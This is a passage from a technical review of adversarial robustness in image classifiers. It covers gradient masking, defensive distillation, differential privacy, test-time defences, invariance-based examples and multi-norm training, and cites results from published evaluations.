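Small gradients do not matter to FGSM or PGD in exact arithmetic, since both attacks use only the sign. Computers, however, usually store these numbers in single precision, where the smallest positive value is $2^{-149}$ and anything below half of that rounds to zero. The bound $e^{-M}$ falls below this point when

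$$M > 150 \ln 2 \approx 104$$

If every wrong class scores far enough below the correct one, the computed gradient is exactly zero. FGSM then returns the original image, and PGD stays at its random starting point.

The gradient deteriorates well before that. Once the margin exceeds about 17, single precision rounds $p_y$ to exactly one, so $p_y - 1$ becomes zero. The computed gradient keeps the terms that raise the wrong classes' logits but loses the term that lowers the true class's logit. As a result, the attack still moves the image, but in a worse direction.

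Large logits do not make a model robust. Multiplying every logit by 20 changes no label, so every adversarial example remains one. Suppose the undefended model classifies an image correctly with a margin of 120, and the best change within the budget would lower that margin by 150. On the defended model, the margin is 8 and the best change would lower it by 10. The image is vulnerable on both models, but an attack that follows the cross-entropy gradient will normally find an adversarial example only on the defended one. If many test images are like this, the defence will appear to have made the model much easier to attack.

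An attacker can avoid the problem by using the logits, for instance by reducing the difference between the true class's logit and the largest of the others. The gradient of that difference contains no vanishing probabilities. Dividing all the logits by a constant before calculating the loss also works. Margins above 104 are probably rare in ordinary classifiers, so an anomaly is more likely to come from the partial damage that begins at a margin of 17 than from an exact zero. A researcher can check the margins by printing the logits.

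A defence by Alfarra and colleagues comes close to a controlled test of how a classifier's confidence affects attacks. Before classifying an image, it adjusts the image to make the classifier more confident in the label it was already going to give. The labels stay the same apart from rare numerical errors, so the true vulnerability should too. Alfarra and colleagues nevertheless reported 79.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a range of attacks. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked the same defence in two ways that do not depend on its confidence. A transfer attack built on the original classifier left accuracy at 63.7% both with and without the defence, and an attack that uses only the predicted labels left it at 66.6% in both cases.

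The extra confidence therefore protected the model from some attacks without removing any adversarial examples. The defence looked good because the defended model was the more confident one. If a researcher had started with the confident model and tested a "defence" that made it less confident, the same attacks would have succeeded more often against the defended model than the undefended one.

### An anomaly that depends on how long the baseline trained

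An undefended model's gradient can also mislead a one-step attack without being close to zero. Gomes attacked several CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM and PGD at a budget of 8/255. Some of the networks had been trained with Jacobian regularisation, a defence that penalises logits that respond strongly to small changes in the input. The table gives the networks' accuracy under attack.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
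|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 20 epochs | 81.5% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, 100 epochs | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0% |
| Jacobian regularisation, weak | 77.5% | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| Jacobian regularisation, medium | 71.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| Jacobian regularisation, strong | 63.5% | 18.5% | 13.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% |

All four defences look harmful under FGSM when compared with an undefended network trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The order reverses under PGD, which fools that undefended network on every image. It also reverses under FGSM if the undefended network is trained for only 20 epochs, because its accuracy is then 3.0%, lower than that of every defended network in the table.

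The 100-epoch network's gradient at the original image was probably a poor guide to the loss a full step away, a problem PGD would have overcome by recalculating the gradient at each step. Longer training also generally makes a network more confident, which may have contributed to the difference, but the gradient cannot have been zero everywhere, or PGD would have failed as well.

Part of the anomaly also comes from the choice of denominator. Among the images that each network labelled correctly before the attack, FGSM succeeded on 56% for the 100-epoch network and 47% for the PGD-trained one, so adversarial training no longer looks harmful. For the Jacobian networks, the rates are between 71% and 85%, and the anomaly disappears only when PGD is used instead of FGSM.

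### Defensive distillation and inflated logits

Defensive distillation is the historical example of a defence that inflates the logits. It uses a temperature $T$, which divides the network's logits before they are turned into probabilities. The developer trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second network at the same temperature, using the first network's output probabilities as labels. At test time, the developer sets the second network's temperature back to 1.

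The second network has to learn logits about 100 times larger than usual to give confident answers while dividing them by 100. Once the division stops, the network computes probabilities from the full logits. A margin of 5 in an ordinary network becomes about 500, far above the 104 at which the gradient disappears.

Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* cites a drop in the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5% with defensive distillation. Their own attacks, which worked on the logits, succeeded on 100% of images with or without distillation. The defence had stopped the existing attacks from calculating the gradient but had not removed the adversarial examples.

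Once an attack gets around the inflated logits, a distilled network has no remaining advantage over an undefended one and could prove slightly more or less robust. DEEPSEC is poor evidence of whether distilled networks do worse because, as Carlini objected, it only tested them on images built to fool undefended models. A real comparison would need new attacks built against each network using its logits.

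A distilled network can also serve as the baseline for another defence. If the second defence shrinks the logits, for example by penalising overconfidence, a standard gradient attack that failed on the baseline may succeed, although the baseline was not robust either.

### Private training that makes a network easier to fool

Some changes to a model protect against something other than adversarial examples. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single person's data from the output of an algorithm. A randomised training procedure $\mathcal{K}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one entry and any set of outcomes $S$,

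$$\Pr[\mathcal{K}(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{K}(D_2) \in S] + \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a privacy budget, unrelated to the perturbation budget of an attack. The standard way to train such a network is DP-SGD. It shrinks each training example's gradient with respect to the weights to a size of at most $C$, then adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$, so that no single example has much influence on the final network.

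*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) examines how DP-SGD affects adversarial robustness. An earlier study by Tursynbek and colleagues had found that some private networks seemed to resist gradient attacks better than ordinary ones. Boenisch and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks, one based on LeNet and one custom, with and without DP-SGD. They attacked each network on 1,000 test images that it had labelled correctly before the attack, so a loss of clean accuracy could not inflate the success rate, though the images differed between networks.

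With PGD at a budget of 0.3, the success rate generally reached 100% after enough steps. On the custom network with $\sigma$ of 2 or 3 and $C$ of 10, it levelled off below 100% after about ten steps. When tested with PGD alone, this network appeared more robust with strong noise.

The Boundary attack, which uses no gradients, gave the opposite result. It starts with an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping only steps that leave it misclassified. The table shows how often the attack came within a Euclidean distance of 1 or 2 of the original. A distance of 1 allows, for example, changing 100 of MNIST's 784 pixels by a tenth of the full brightness range each.

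| $\sigma$ | $C$ | Noise $\sigma C$ | Custom, distance 1 | Custom, distance 2 | LeNet, distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | | | 19.1% | 83.2% | 27.5% |
| 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 21.6% | 70.9% | 38.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 22.6% | 72.4% | 36.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 26.0% | 74.1% | 40.9% |
| 1.3 | 3 | 3.9 | 26.6% | 77.6% | 41.3% |
| 1.3 | 5 | 6.5 | 51.3% | 94.2% | 49.7% |
| 1.3 | 10 | 13 | 86.9% | 99.9% | 57.2% |
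| 2 | 10 | 20 | 98.3% | 100% | 65.2% |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 93.6% | 100% | 91.5% |

At a distance of 1, the attack succeeded on 19.1% of images with ordinary training and 98.3% with $\sigma = 2$ and $C = 10$, one of the settings where PGD had stalled. The success rate rose with almost every increase in noise on both designs. Limiting the gradients without adding noise did not raise the success rate on the custom network. With $C = 10$ and $\sigma = 0$, it was 17.0%, slightly lower than with ordinary training.

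This is strong evidence that private training with a lot of noise made these networks more vulnerable. The C&W attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, gives a second estimate in case the Boundary attack was weak against the ordinary network. It needed a change of 1.20 to reach 100% success on the ordinary custom network, and 0.29 on the one with $\sigma = 2$ and $C = 10$. Masking can only make such a distance look too long, so the private network's true figure is 0.29 or less. For the two networks to be equally vulnerable, the attack would have had to overestimate the distance by a factor of four on the ordinary network, a small undefended classifier and so the easiest kind of target.

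The results for mild privacy settings are much less clear. With $C = 1$, the custom network looks slightly more vulnerable than the ordinary one at a distance of 1 and considerably more robust at a distance of 2. But C&W reached 100% success on all of these networks with changes of 1.41 or less. If these figures are the largest change any image needed, every image was vulnerable at a distance of 2, with or without privacy, and the Boundary attack's lower success rates only reflect how often it failed. If they are averages, some images may have needed changes larger than 2, and the private networks could have a real advantage at that distance. On LeNet, C&W needed smaller changes for every private setting than for ordinary training.

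Boenisch and colleagues also looked for settings that would mask the gradients as strongly as possible while keeping accuracy fairly high, and found three. Most of the gradients in the resulting networks were zero, and the rest were extremely large. C&W, which uses gradients, needed changes of 1.34 to 1.82 to fool these networks every time, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary network, so they seemed more robust. But they seemed several times more vulnerable to the Boundary attack, which found adversarial examples within a distance of 1 for 81% to 95% of their images, compared with 19% for the ordinary network.

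It is less certain why noise makes a network vulnerable. Boenisch and colleagues suggest that larger gradients allow a small change in the image to have a larger effect, and that private training breaks the space of images into smaller regions with different labels, so that a wrong label is never far away. Their experiments don't test either explanation directly. They cover only MNIST and give one success rate per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs. Differences of two or three points in the table may therefore be chance, but the rise from 19% to 98% is too large to be chance.

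### Defences that optimise at test time

A static defence stays fixed after training. Croce and colleagues examined what they call adaptive test-time defences, which run an optimisation for every image they classify, either to "purify" the image or to adjust the network. Here "adaptive" describes the defence, not the attack. These defences commonly use long loops, random choices and auxiliary networks, so their gradients are often hard to use.

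Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine test-time defences on CIFAR-10, adapting the attack to each one, and found every defended model less robust than originally reported. They also attacked the base classifier without the test-time step, so the defended and undefended models differed only in that step. Four of the defences weakened a base classifier that adversarial training had already made robust.

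SODEF, by Kang and colleagues, passes the image's features through a layer designed to damp small disturbances. A defence by Wu and colleagues moves each image in a direction that raises the loss over all classes together, on the theory that wrong labels are easier to change than right ones. AID-purifier, by Hwang and colleagues, uses a second network to estimate how likely it is that an image has been attacked, and alters the image to lower that estimate. Mao and colleagues alter the image to restore structure that natural images normally have. The table shows accuracy under attack with a budget of 8/255.

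| Defence | Inventors' figure for the defended model | Base classifier | Defended model, Croce and colleagues | Change from base, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.8% | 53.9% | 52.2% | −1.7 |
| Wu and colleagues | 65.7% | 63.0% | 61.0% | −2.0 |
| AID-purifier | 52.7% | 49.3% | 43.8% | −5.5 |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.8% | 59.4% | 58.4% | −1.0 |

The original evaluations all suggested that the defences improved on the base classifier. Much of this overestimate came from using transfer attacks built on the base classifier, which avoid the broken gradients but are not adapted to the defence. AID-purifier kept 56.0% accuracy under such a transfer attack, apparently 6.7 points better than the base classifier, but only 43.8% under a direct attack with BPDA.

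Some of the transfer tests were weaker still because AutoAttack, by default, returns the original image when it fails to fool a model. The base classifiers were robust, so AutoAttack failed on more than half of the images, and most of the images used to test the defended model were therefore unaltered. SODEF's accuracy on this test was 60.9%. Croce and colleagues ran a variant of PGD on the same base classifier and kept the altered images even when they had not fooled it. SODEF's accuracy on these images fell to 52.2%, because an image that almost fools the base classifier can still fool the defended one.

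This suggests how purification can do harm. Wu and colleagues' defence may move each image by up to 8/255, the same budget as the attacker's. The base classifier then receives an image that may be as far as 16/255 from the original. If the attacker can predict which way the defence will push the image, the attack can make use of that push. Croce and colleagues observe that the defence can cause a correctly classified image to be misclassified, especially if the image is already near the boundary between two classes.

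The evidence of harm is strongest for AID-purifier. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it lowered the accuracy from 23.3% to 18.2%, a loss close to the one on CIFAR-10. Each test used 1,000 images, so if the two models' results were independent, a difference of about 4.4 points on CIFAR-10 or 3.6 points on CIFAR-100 would be significant at the usual 95% level. Both losses meet that threshold. Croce and colleagues also attacked the base classifiers with AutoAttack, which is strong against ordinary adversarially trained networks, so a weak baseline attack probably doesn't explain the losses. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, AID-purifier raised the accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, but the base classifier there was poor, and Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% from standard adversarial training alone.

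The other three losses are between one and two points, or 10 to 20 images out of 1,000. They are too small to establish harm by the same calculation, though comparing the models image by image could narrow the uncertainty. Croce and colleagues tried Wu and colleagues' defence on three base classifiers, and it lowered the accuracy of only one, leaving the other two practically unchanged. They tested Mao and colleagues' defence on batches of 50 images instead of 512, and accept that this may have weakened it. The evidence of harm is slightly stronger for SODEF, because its accuracy also fell by 0.9 points when the attack's budget was measured in Euclidean distance.

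Even where the harm is uncertain, the defences don't provide the benefit claimed for them. Four of the remaining five did somewhat better than their base classifiers, and Alfarra and colleagues' made no difference. The largest gain came from a purifier by Yoon and colleagues, which raised the accuracy of a classifier with no robustness of its own from 0% to 33.7%. That is still far below what adversarial training achieves, and the purifier makes each classification take 176 times as long.

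## Adversarial training attacked with changes it was not trained for

Adversarial training held up against the attacks that broke most of the defences in the previous section. However, its min-max objective covers only changes within one perturbation budget, and penalises the network if any of them changes a correct answer. A network can satisfy the objective by responding less to parts of the image that matter. It can also become easier to fool with changes outside the budget, such as moving a digit three pixels to the side.

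### Changes that alter the true label

In an ordinary adversarial example, the attacker changes the model's answer while the true label stays the same. An attacker can also change the true label without changing the model's answer, for example by adding a few strokes to a handwritten 3 until everybody reads it as a 5 but the classifier still answers 3. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) argues that training against ordinary adversarial examples can make a model more vulnerable to these invariance-based ones.

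The formal definition comes from Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. It uses an oracle $\mathcal{O}$, which gives every image its true label, or the symbol $\bot$ if the image has no clear label. In practice, the oracle is a group of people. If a classifier $f$ labels an image $x$ correctly, then $x^*$ is an invariance-based adversarial example within the budget $\epsilon$ when

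$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \notin \{\mathcal{O}(x), \bot\}, \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \epsilon$$

Without the limit on distance, the attack would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of an 8 with an unaltered picture of another digit that the classifier already mistakes for an 8.

The usual definition of an adversarial example omits the oracle, on the assumption that no change within the budget alters the true label.

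### Why a large budget forces a mistake

Suppose each image is a point on a plane, and its true class depends only on its horizontal position, with class A to the left of 1 and class B to the right. Suppose also that a classifier must give the same answer everywhere within a distance of 1.5 from the point $(0, 0)$, which belongs to A. The point $(1.2, 0)$ lies inside that circle but belongs to B, so a classifier that labels $(0, 0)$ correctly must label $(1.2, 0)$ incorrectly. More data or a larger network would not help, because the error follows from the requirement.

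A radius of 0.8 avoids this, but it allows the classifier to change its answer at $(0, 2)$. That point differs from the original only in its vertical position, which doesn't affect the class, so changing the answer there would also be an error. A circle small enough to stay inside the class is too small to cover all the harmless changes. A tall, narrow shape would fit better, but drawing it requires knowing which direction affects the class.

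Tramèr and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a distance measure "aligned with the oracle" if every input is closer to all the inputs in its own class than to any input in another class. Anyone who had such a measure could classify perfectly by keeping one example of each class and giving each new input the class of the nearest example. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem.

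Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives an image $x$ a different true label. If the budget is at least $\epsilon^*(x)$, a classifier whose answer stays constant within the budget must have an invariance-based adversarial example for $x$. No other classifier can be more vulnerable to this kind of attack on that image.

The extreme case is a classifier that gives the same answer to every image, like the small networks that collapsed in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Its answer stays the same even when an image is changed enough to change its true label. Jacobsen and colleagues also describe a more realistic case, a classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. Most pixels in MNIST are already close to one or the other, so this step reduces accuracy very little and removes most small perturbations. But it also removes strokes that people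 can see. Jacobsen and colleagues show two images that people read as a 1 and a 4 but that become identical after this step.

### How the examples were made and labelled

Tramèr and colleagues started from 100 MNIST test images. For each one, their algorithm slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits, then looked for the closest match. One version of the attack limits the number of changed pixels, known as the $\ell_0$ norm. It groups the pixels that differ between the two images into clusters, then uses a generative network to judge which clusters are enough to turn one digit into the other. Successful attacks changed about 26 of an image's 784 pixels. The $\ell_\infty$ version moves every pixel towards the other digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 test images by hand under the same kinds of limit.

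Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The $\ell_0$ attack succeeded on 55% of images. The automated $\ell_\infty$ attack succeeded on 21% with a budget of 0.3 and 37% with a budget of 0.4. Editing by hand raised those two rates to 26% and 88%.

The 55% figure is probably too high for a 70% rule. Tramèr and colleagues report 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107. Jacobsen and colleagues seem to describe the same experiment but give 48, 34 and 18, which adds up to 100. For the other seven images, the new label may have been only the most common answer. Both papers used that looser rule to choose images for testing the models.

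### Robust models agree with people less often

The table shows how often each model gave the new label to images that most people labelled differently after the attack. The image counts in the headings are those that fit the published percentages. An asterisk marks an attack outside the limits the defence was designed for.

| Model | $\ell_0$ (55 images) | $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 (21 images) | $\ell_\infty$, 0.4 (37 images) |
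|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| $\ell_0$ Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| PGD training, $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| PGD training, $\ell_2$ budget 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

The $\ell_0$ Sparse defence filters the image with a Fourier transform. ABS compares the image with what a generative model of each digit can produce, and Binary-ABS does the same in black and white.

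Every defended model did worse than the undefended one on all three sets. In the first column, the attack fooled the undefended model on 11 of the 55 images and the two PGD-trained models on 24 and 40. All the models were tested on the same images and scored against the same human labels, so neither the denominator nor the scoring can explain the difference.

The choice of undefended model could explain some of it. In the 2019 paper, the undefended model agreed with people on only 54% of the $\ell_0$ images, while the defended models had the same scores as in the table. Compared with that undefended model, ABS and the $\ell_\infty$-trained network look slightly better. It scored 0% on the $\ell_\infty$ images, so no model could do worse. The undefended model in the 2020 paper is a ResNet-18, whereas the defended models came from earlier papers and had their own architectures. The table therefore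 mixes the effect of the defence with the effect of the architecture.

A second experiment by Tramèr and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained networks of a single design with PGD, using budgets from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the training budget rose. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 was more vulnerable than the undefended one to invariance attacks at 0.3 and above, so its insensitivity extended beyond its training budget. It had little protection at those distances against ordinary PGD, which reduced its accuracy to 6% at 0.3 and 0% at 0.4.

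Provable robustness does not prevent these errors either. A defence by Zhang and colleagues is proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of MNIST test images under any $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. People had changed their answer on 37% of the first set and 88% of the second, so a model that never responded to an edit would agree with them exactly as often. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's label stays the same, which is an error when the edit changes the label people give.

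The undefended model has an advantage in these comparisons because nobody fitted the attack to it. An attacker with access to its weights could turn a 3 into a 5, then add a small ordinary perturbation that makes the network classify the image as a 3 again. Tramèr and colleagues did not test this, because human labels are expensive and they used one attack for all models. It would probably work often, since PGD with a budget of 0.3 reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 0%, compared with 92% for the network trained at that budget. The best white-box attack might therefore succeed about equally often on both. The experiments do show that adversarial training helps an attacker who changes what the image depicts without calculating anything about the model.

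### How a network can be too robust and still accurate

A network can miss visible changes to a digit and still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues use a small invented dataset to explain why. In simplified form, each input has two measurements. The first is either $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, and its sign is the true class. The second is either $+1$ or $-1$. Across all the inputs that could occur, its sign matches the true class barely more than half the time. In the dataset it matches 95% of the time, because the people who compiled it removed unusual cases.

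Adversarial training with a budget of 0.99 makes the first measurement useless, because the attacker can reverse its sign with a change of just over 0.5. The attacker can't reverse the sign of the second measurement, so the training favours a classifier that relies on the second alone. This classifier has 95% clean accuracy and 95% measured robust accuracy. But if someone changes the first measurement from $+0.5$ to $-0.1$, the true class changes and the classifier's answer does not. A classifier that used the first measurement would have classified the changed input correctly.

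MNIST probably contains features like the second measurement. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels, which is a poor guide to whether a shape is an 8 in general but a fairly good one within MNIST, where the digits are all centred and upright. When they also rotated and shifted the training images, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

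### Retraining on relabelled digits

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with one network design, then tried to make the network less vulnerable to invariance-based examples. They generated 500 of these examples with the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues, asked ten people to label them, and added them to the training in several ways. The last column of the table shows how often each network agreed with people on the hand-edited images.

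| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 0.3 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD, then invariance examples with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| PGD, then invariance examples with the algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| PGD and invariance examples together, human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

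Adversarial training lowered the agreement by 22.1 points, far more than the 3.7-point drop on clean images. Retraining afterwards with human labels recovered 9.1 of the 22.1 points but lowered accuracy under PGD by 36.8 points. Training on both kinds of example at once worked better, but the network still did worse than the PGD-trained one under PGD and worse than the undefended one on the edited images. Using the algorithm's labels gave much worse results, because the algorithm often fails to produce the intended digit.

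Rauter and colleagues say they tested on 100 edited images, but 57.9% of 100 is not a whole number of images. With about 100 images, two independent results must differ by roughly 13 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The original loss is well above that threshold, but the gains from retraining are at or below it. The results also fluctuated during training. At one point the jointly trained network reached 87% under PGD and 76% on the edited images, but choosing the best point by its test results makes a method look better than it is.

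### Digits shifted by three pixels

The true label of an invariance-based example can be open to question. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) used changes that leave little doubt about the label. They rotated MNIST digits by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels in each direction, then measured the accuracy of a network trained normally and one trained with $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training.

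| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Gradient search, shifts and rotations | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Worst of 10 random shifts and rotations | 73.3% | 51.2% |
| Grid search, shifts and rotations | 26.0% | 1.2% |
| Grid search, shifts only | 89.8% | 34.1% |
| Grid search, rotations only | 71.0% | 72.0% |

The grid search tries 775 combinations of shift and rotation on every image and does not depend on gradients. An attacker has only three numbers to choose, so a search of this size covers most of what the threat model allows. The measured success rates should therefore be close to the true vulnerability of both networks, an estimate that other attacks rarely allow. With shifts alone, the attack succeeded on about 10% of images without the defence and 66% with it. A weak attack on the undefended network can't plausibly explain a gap that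 large.

The gradient search hid this almost completely and even made the defended network look slightly better. Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss has many local peaks and flat regions as an image moves and turns, so following the gradient usually fails to find an effective attack. They don't explain why adversarial training made shifts so much more damaging. This may be another effect of centred training images, which let a network rely on the position of bright pixels.

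The harm did not appear on CIFAR-10. Under the full grid search, accuracy was 2.8% with ordinary training and 6.0% with adversarial training. With shifts alone, the defended network was less accurate than the undefended one (59.0% compared with 66.2%), but it started from a lower clean accuracy and kept 74% of it, while the undefended network kept 71%.

### Training against one type of change and testing with another

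In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran a larger comparison on photographs. They trained each ResNet-50 network on 100 ImageNet classes against one type of attack at one strength, then tested the networks with 32 attacks of five types. Three types limit the change in pixel values by the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$ norm. The fourth alters the compressed JPEG version of the image, and the fifth, elastic deformation, bends the image by moving its pixels smoothly.

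The clearest harm came from training against elastic deformation. Training at strengths of 4 and above generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against the other four types. This loss is relative to networks trained against weaker elastic attacks, so it does not show that the networks were worse than an undefended one. Kang and colleagues also warn that the choice of strengths can create false patterns. When they left out the weakest elastic attacks, training against the other types seemed to give almost no protection against elastic deformation, although it did protect against weak versions.

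Their follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), includes an undefended network. To compare attacks of different strengths, it divides a network's accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy that training against that attack achieves:

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

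Here $\text{Acc}$ is the network's accuracy under attack $A$ at each of six strengths, and $\text{ATA}$ is the best accuracy from adversarial training at the same strength. The table gives scores for networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with budgets on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The last column gives the average score for six attacks that none of them were trained against: $\ell_1$, elastic, JPEG, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise.

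| $\ell_\infty$ training budget | Clean accuracy | $\ell_\infty$ score | $\ell_2$ score | Average for six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

All the defended networks did much better than the undefended one, even against attacks they had not trained on. But raising the training budget from 4 to 32 increased the $\ell_\infty$ score by 16 points while the $\ell_2$ score fell by almost 32 and the average for the other attacks by more than 10. Whether the larger budget counts as harmful depends on the baseline, because it gives less protection against these untrained attacks, on average, than a budget of 4 but more than no defence. Average scores can also hide exceptions. $\ell_2$ training substantially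 improved the score against every other attack except fog.

### Training against several types at once

Training against more than one type of change helped little in experiments by Kang and colleagues, and sometimes did harm. They attacked each training image in two ways and trained on whichever version caused the larger loss. Combining $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks gave a best average score of 50.9 against the six other attacks, compared with 50.7 for $\ell_2$ alone, and took twice as much computation. Other combinations lowered the scores. A network trained against strong $\ell_1$ attacks scored 87 against $\ell_1$ and 59 against $\ell_\infty$. When the training also included $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 8, the scores fell to 62 and 44, so the network became more vulnerable even to the type of attack that had been added.

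Recent work usually measures success by union accuracy, the share of images that a model still labels correctly under all the attacks tested. *S2O* (2026) points out that this can never exceed the accuracy under the most damaging single attack. It is often well below that, because different attacks fool the model on different images. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which combines several specialised networks, reports 28.4% accuracy under $\ell_1$ attacks on CIFAR-100 but a union accuracy of 18.2% over $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Two earlier methods reached 15.9% and 15.2%. On ImageNet-100, Robust CurveMoE reached 39.7%, about two points more than the better earlier method.

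Readers should check how a paper defines "union" accuracy. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of the accuracies under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. A model with 50% accuracy under one and 30% under the other would score 40% on this measure, but its strict union accuracy, which counts only inputs classified correctly under both attacks, could not exceed 30%.

A model tested against only one norm can look much safer than it is. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, and found that accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the worst of several norms than under $\ell_\infty$ alone. For models trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $\ell_1$ attacks were consistently the most damaging. These losses show how far a defence falls short of general robustness, but showing that it made the models more vulnerable would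 require the same tests on undefended models.

Training on every type of attack is not a practical solution either. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes trade-offs between types of robustness as inherent and notes that training against many attacks takes significant computation. Developers also cannot include attacks that nobody has thought of yet. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) observes that little is known about which other attacks a given defence will resist. It also notes that stronger regularisation can improve resistance to unforeseen attacks but lowers clean accuracy.

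### Whether attacks outside the threat model count

Most of these attacks fall outside the threat model the defence was trained for. A developer who trains a network against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3 makes no promise about shifted digits or bent photographs, so the network's failure on them does not disprove any claim. A defence can lower true vulnerability under one threat model while raising it under another. But an attacker does not have to keep to the developer's threat model. Someone deciding whether to use the MNIST network of Engstrom and colleagues needs to know that it fails on two thirds of digits when an attacker can shift them slightly, compared with a tenth for an undefended network.

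The objection is weaker for the invariance-based examples, because many of them stay within the limits the defences were designed for. Tramèr and colleagues mark the examples that exceed these limits and say they should not count as attacks. Excluding these leaves eight of the fifteen results for defended models in their table, and all eight are below the undefended model's.

Another objection is that the MNIST budgets were too large. If a change of 0.4 can turn a 3 into a 5, nobody should train a network to ignore changes of that size, and whoever chose the budget is at fault. But researchers used the budget as a stand-in for "changes that do not alter the label" because they could not define that set directly. They then reported robust accuracy as if every change within the budget belonged to the set. When a change within the budget does alter the label, robust accuracy counts a wrong answer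 as correct, and adversarial training teaches the network to give that answer.

A smaller budget would help, but no single number suits every image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others, so a budget that is safe for one image may be too large for another and smaller than necessary for a third. Even with a smaller budget, the insensitivity can extend to changes beyond it, as it did in the network trained at 0.2. This matters only to someone who cares about changes of that size.

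The objection is stronger for photographs. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, which is roughly a tenth of the MNIST budget. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers, and they suspect that defences aimed at 32/255 are already too insensitive. Neither point shows that a change of 8/255 can alter what people see. Tramèr and colleagues expect the problem to appear on harder datasets once researchers can train networks that resist larger changes, particularly where the object is small. In one ImageNet photograph, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an $\ell_2$ distance of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier that ignored every change of that size would still label the pineapple a goldfinch.

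## Transfer attacks built on a model with the same defence

Adversarial training changes which parts of an image a network responds to, and therefore which surrogates work well against it. Switching surrogates can change whether the same transfer attack succeeds more often against the defended or the undefended model.

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked two networks with TI-FGSM, a version of FGSM that takes several steps and smooths the gradient. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 4/255, and built the attack on two surrogates of the same design, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. The table gives the share of all 5,000 images on which the attack changed the target's answer.

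| Surrogate | Undefended ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.5% | 2.0% |
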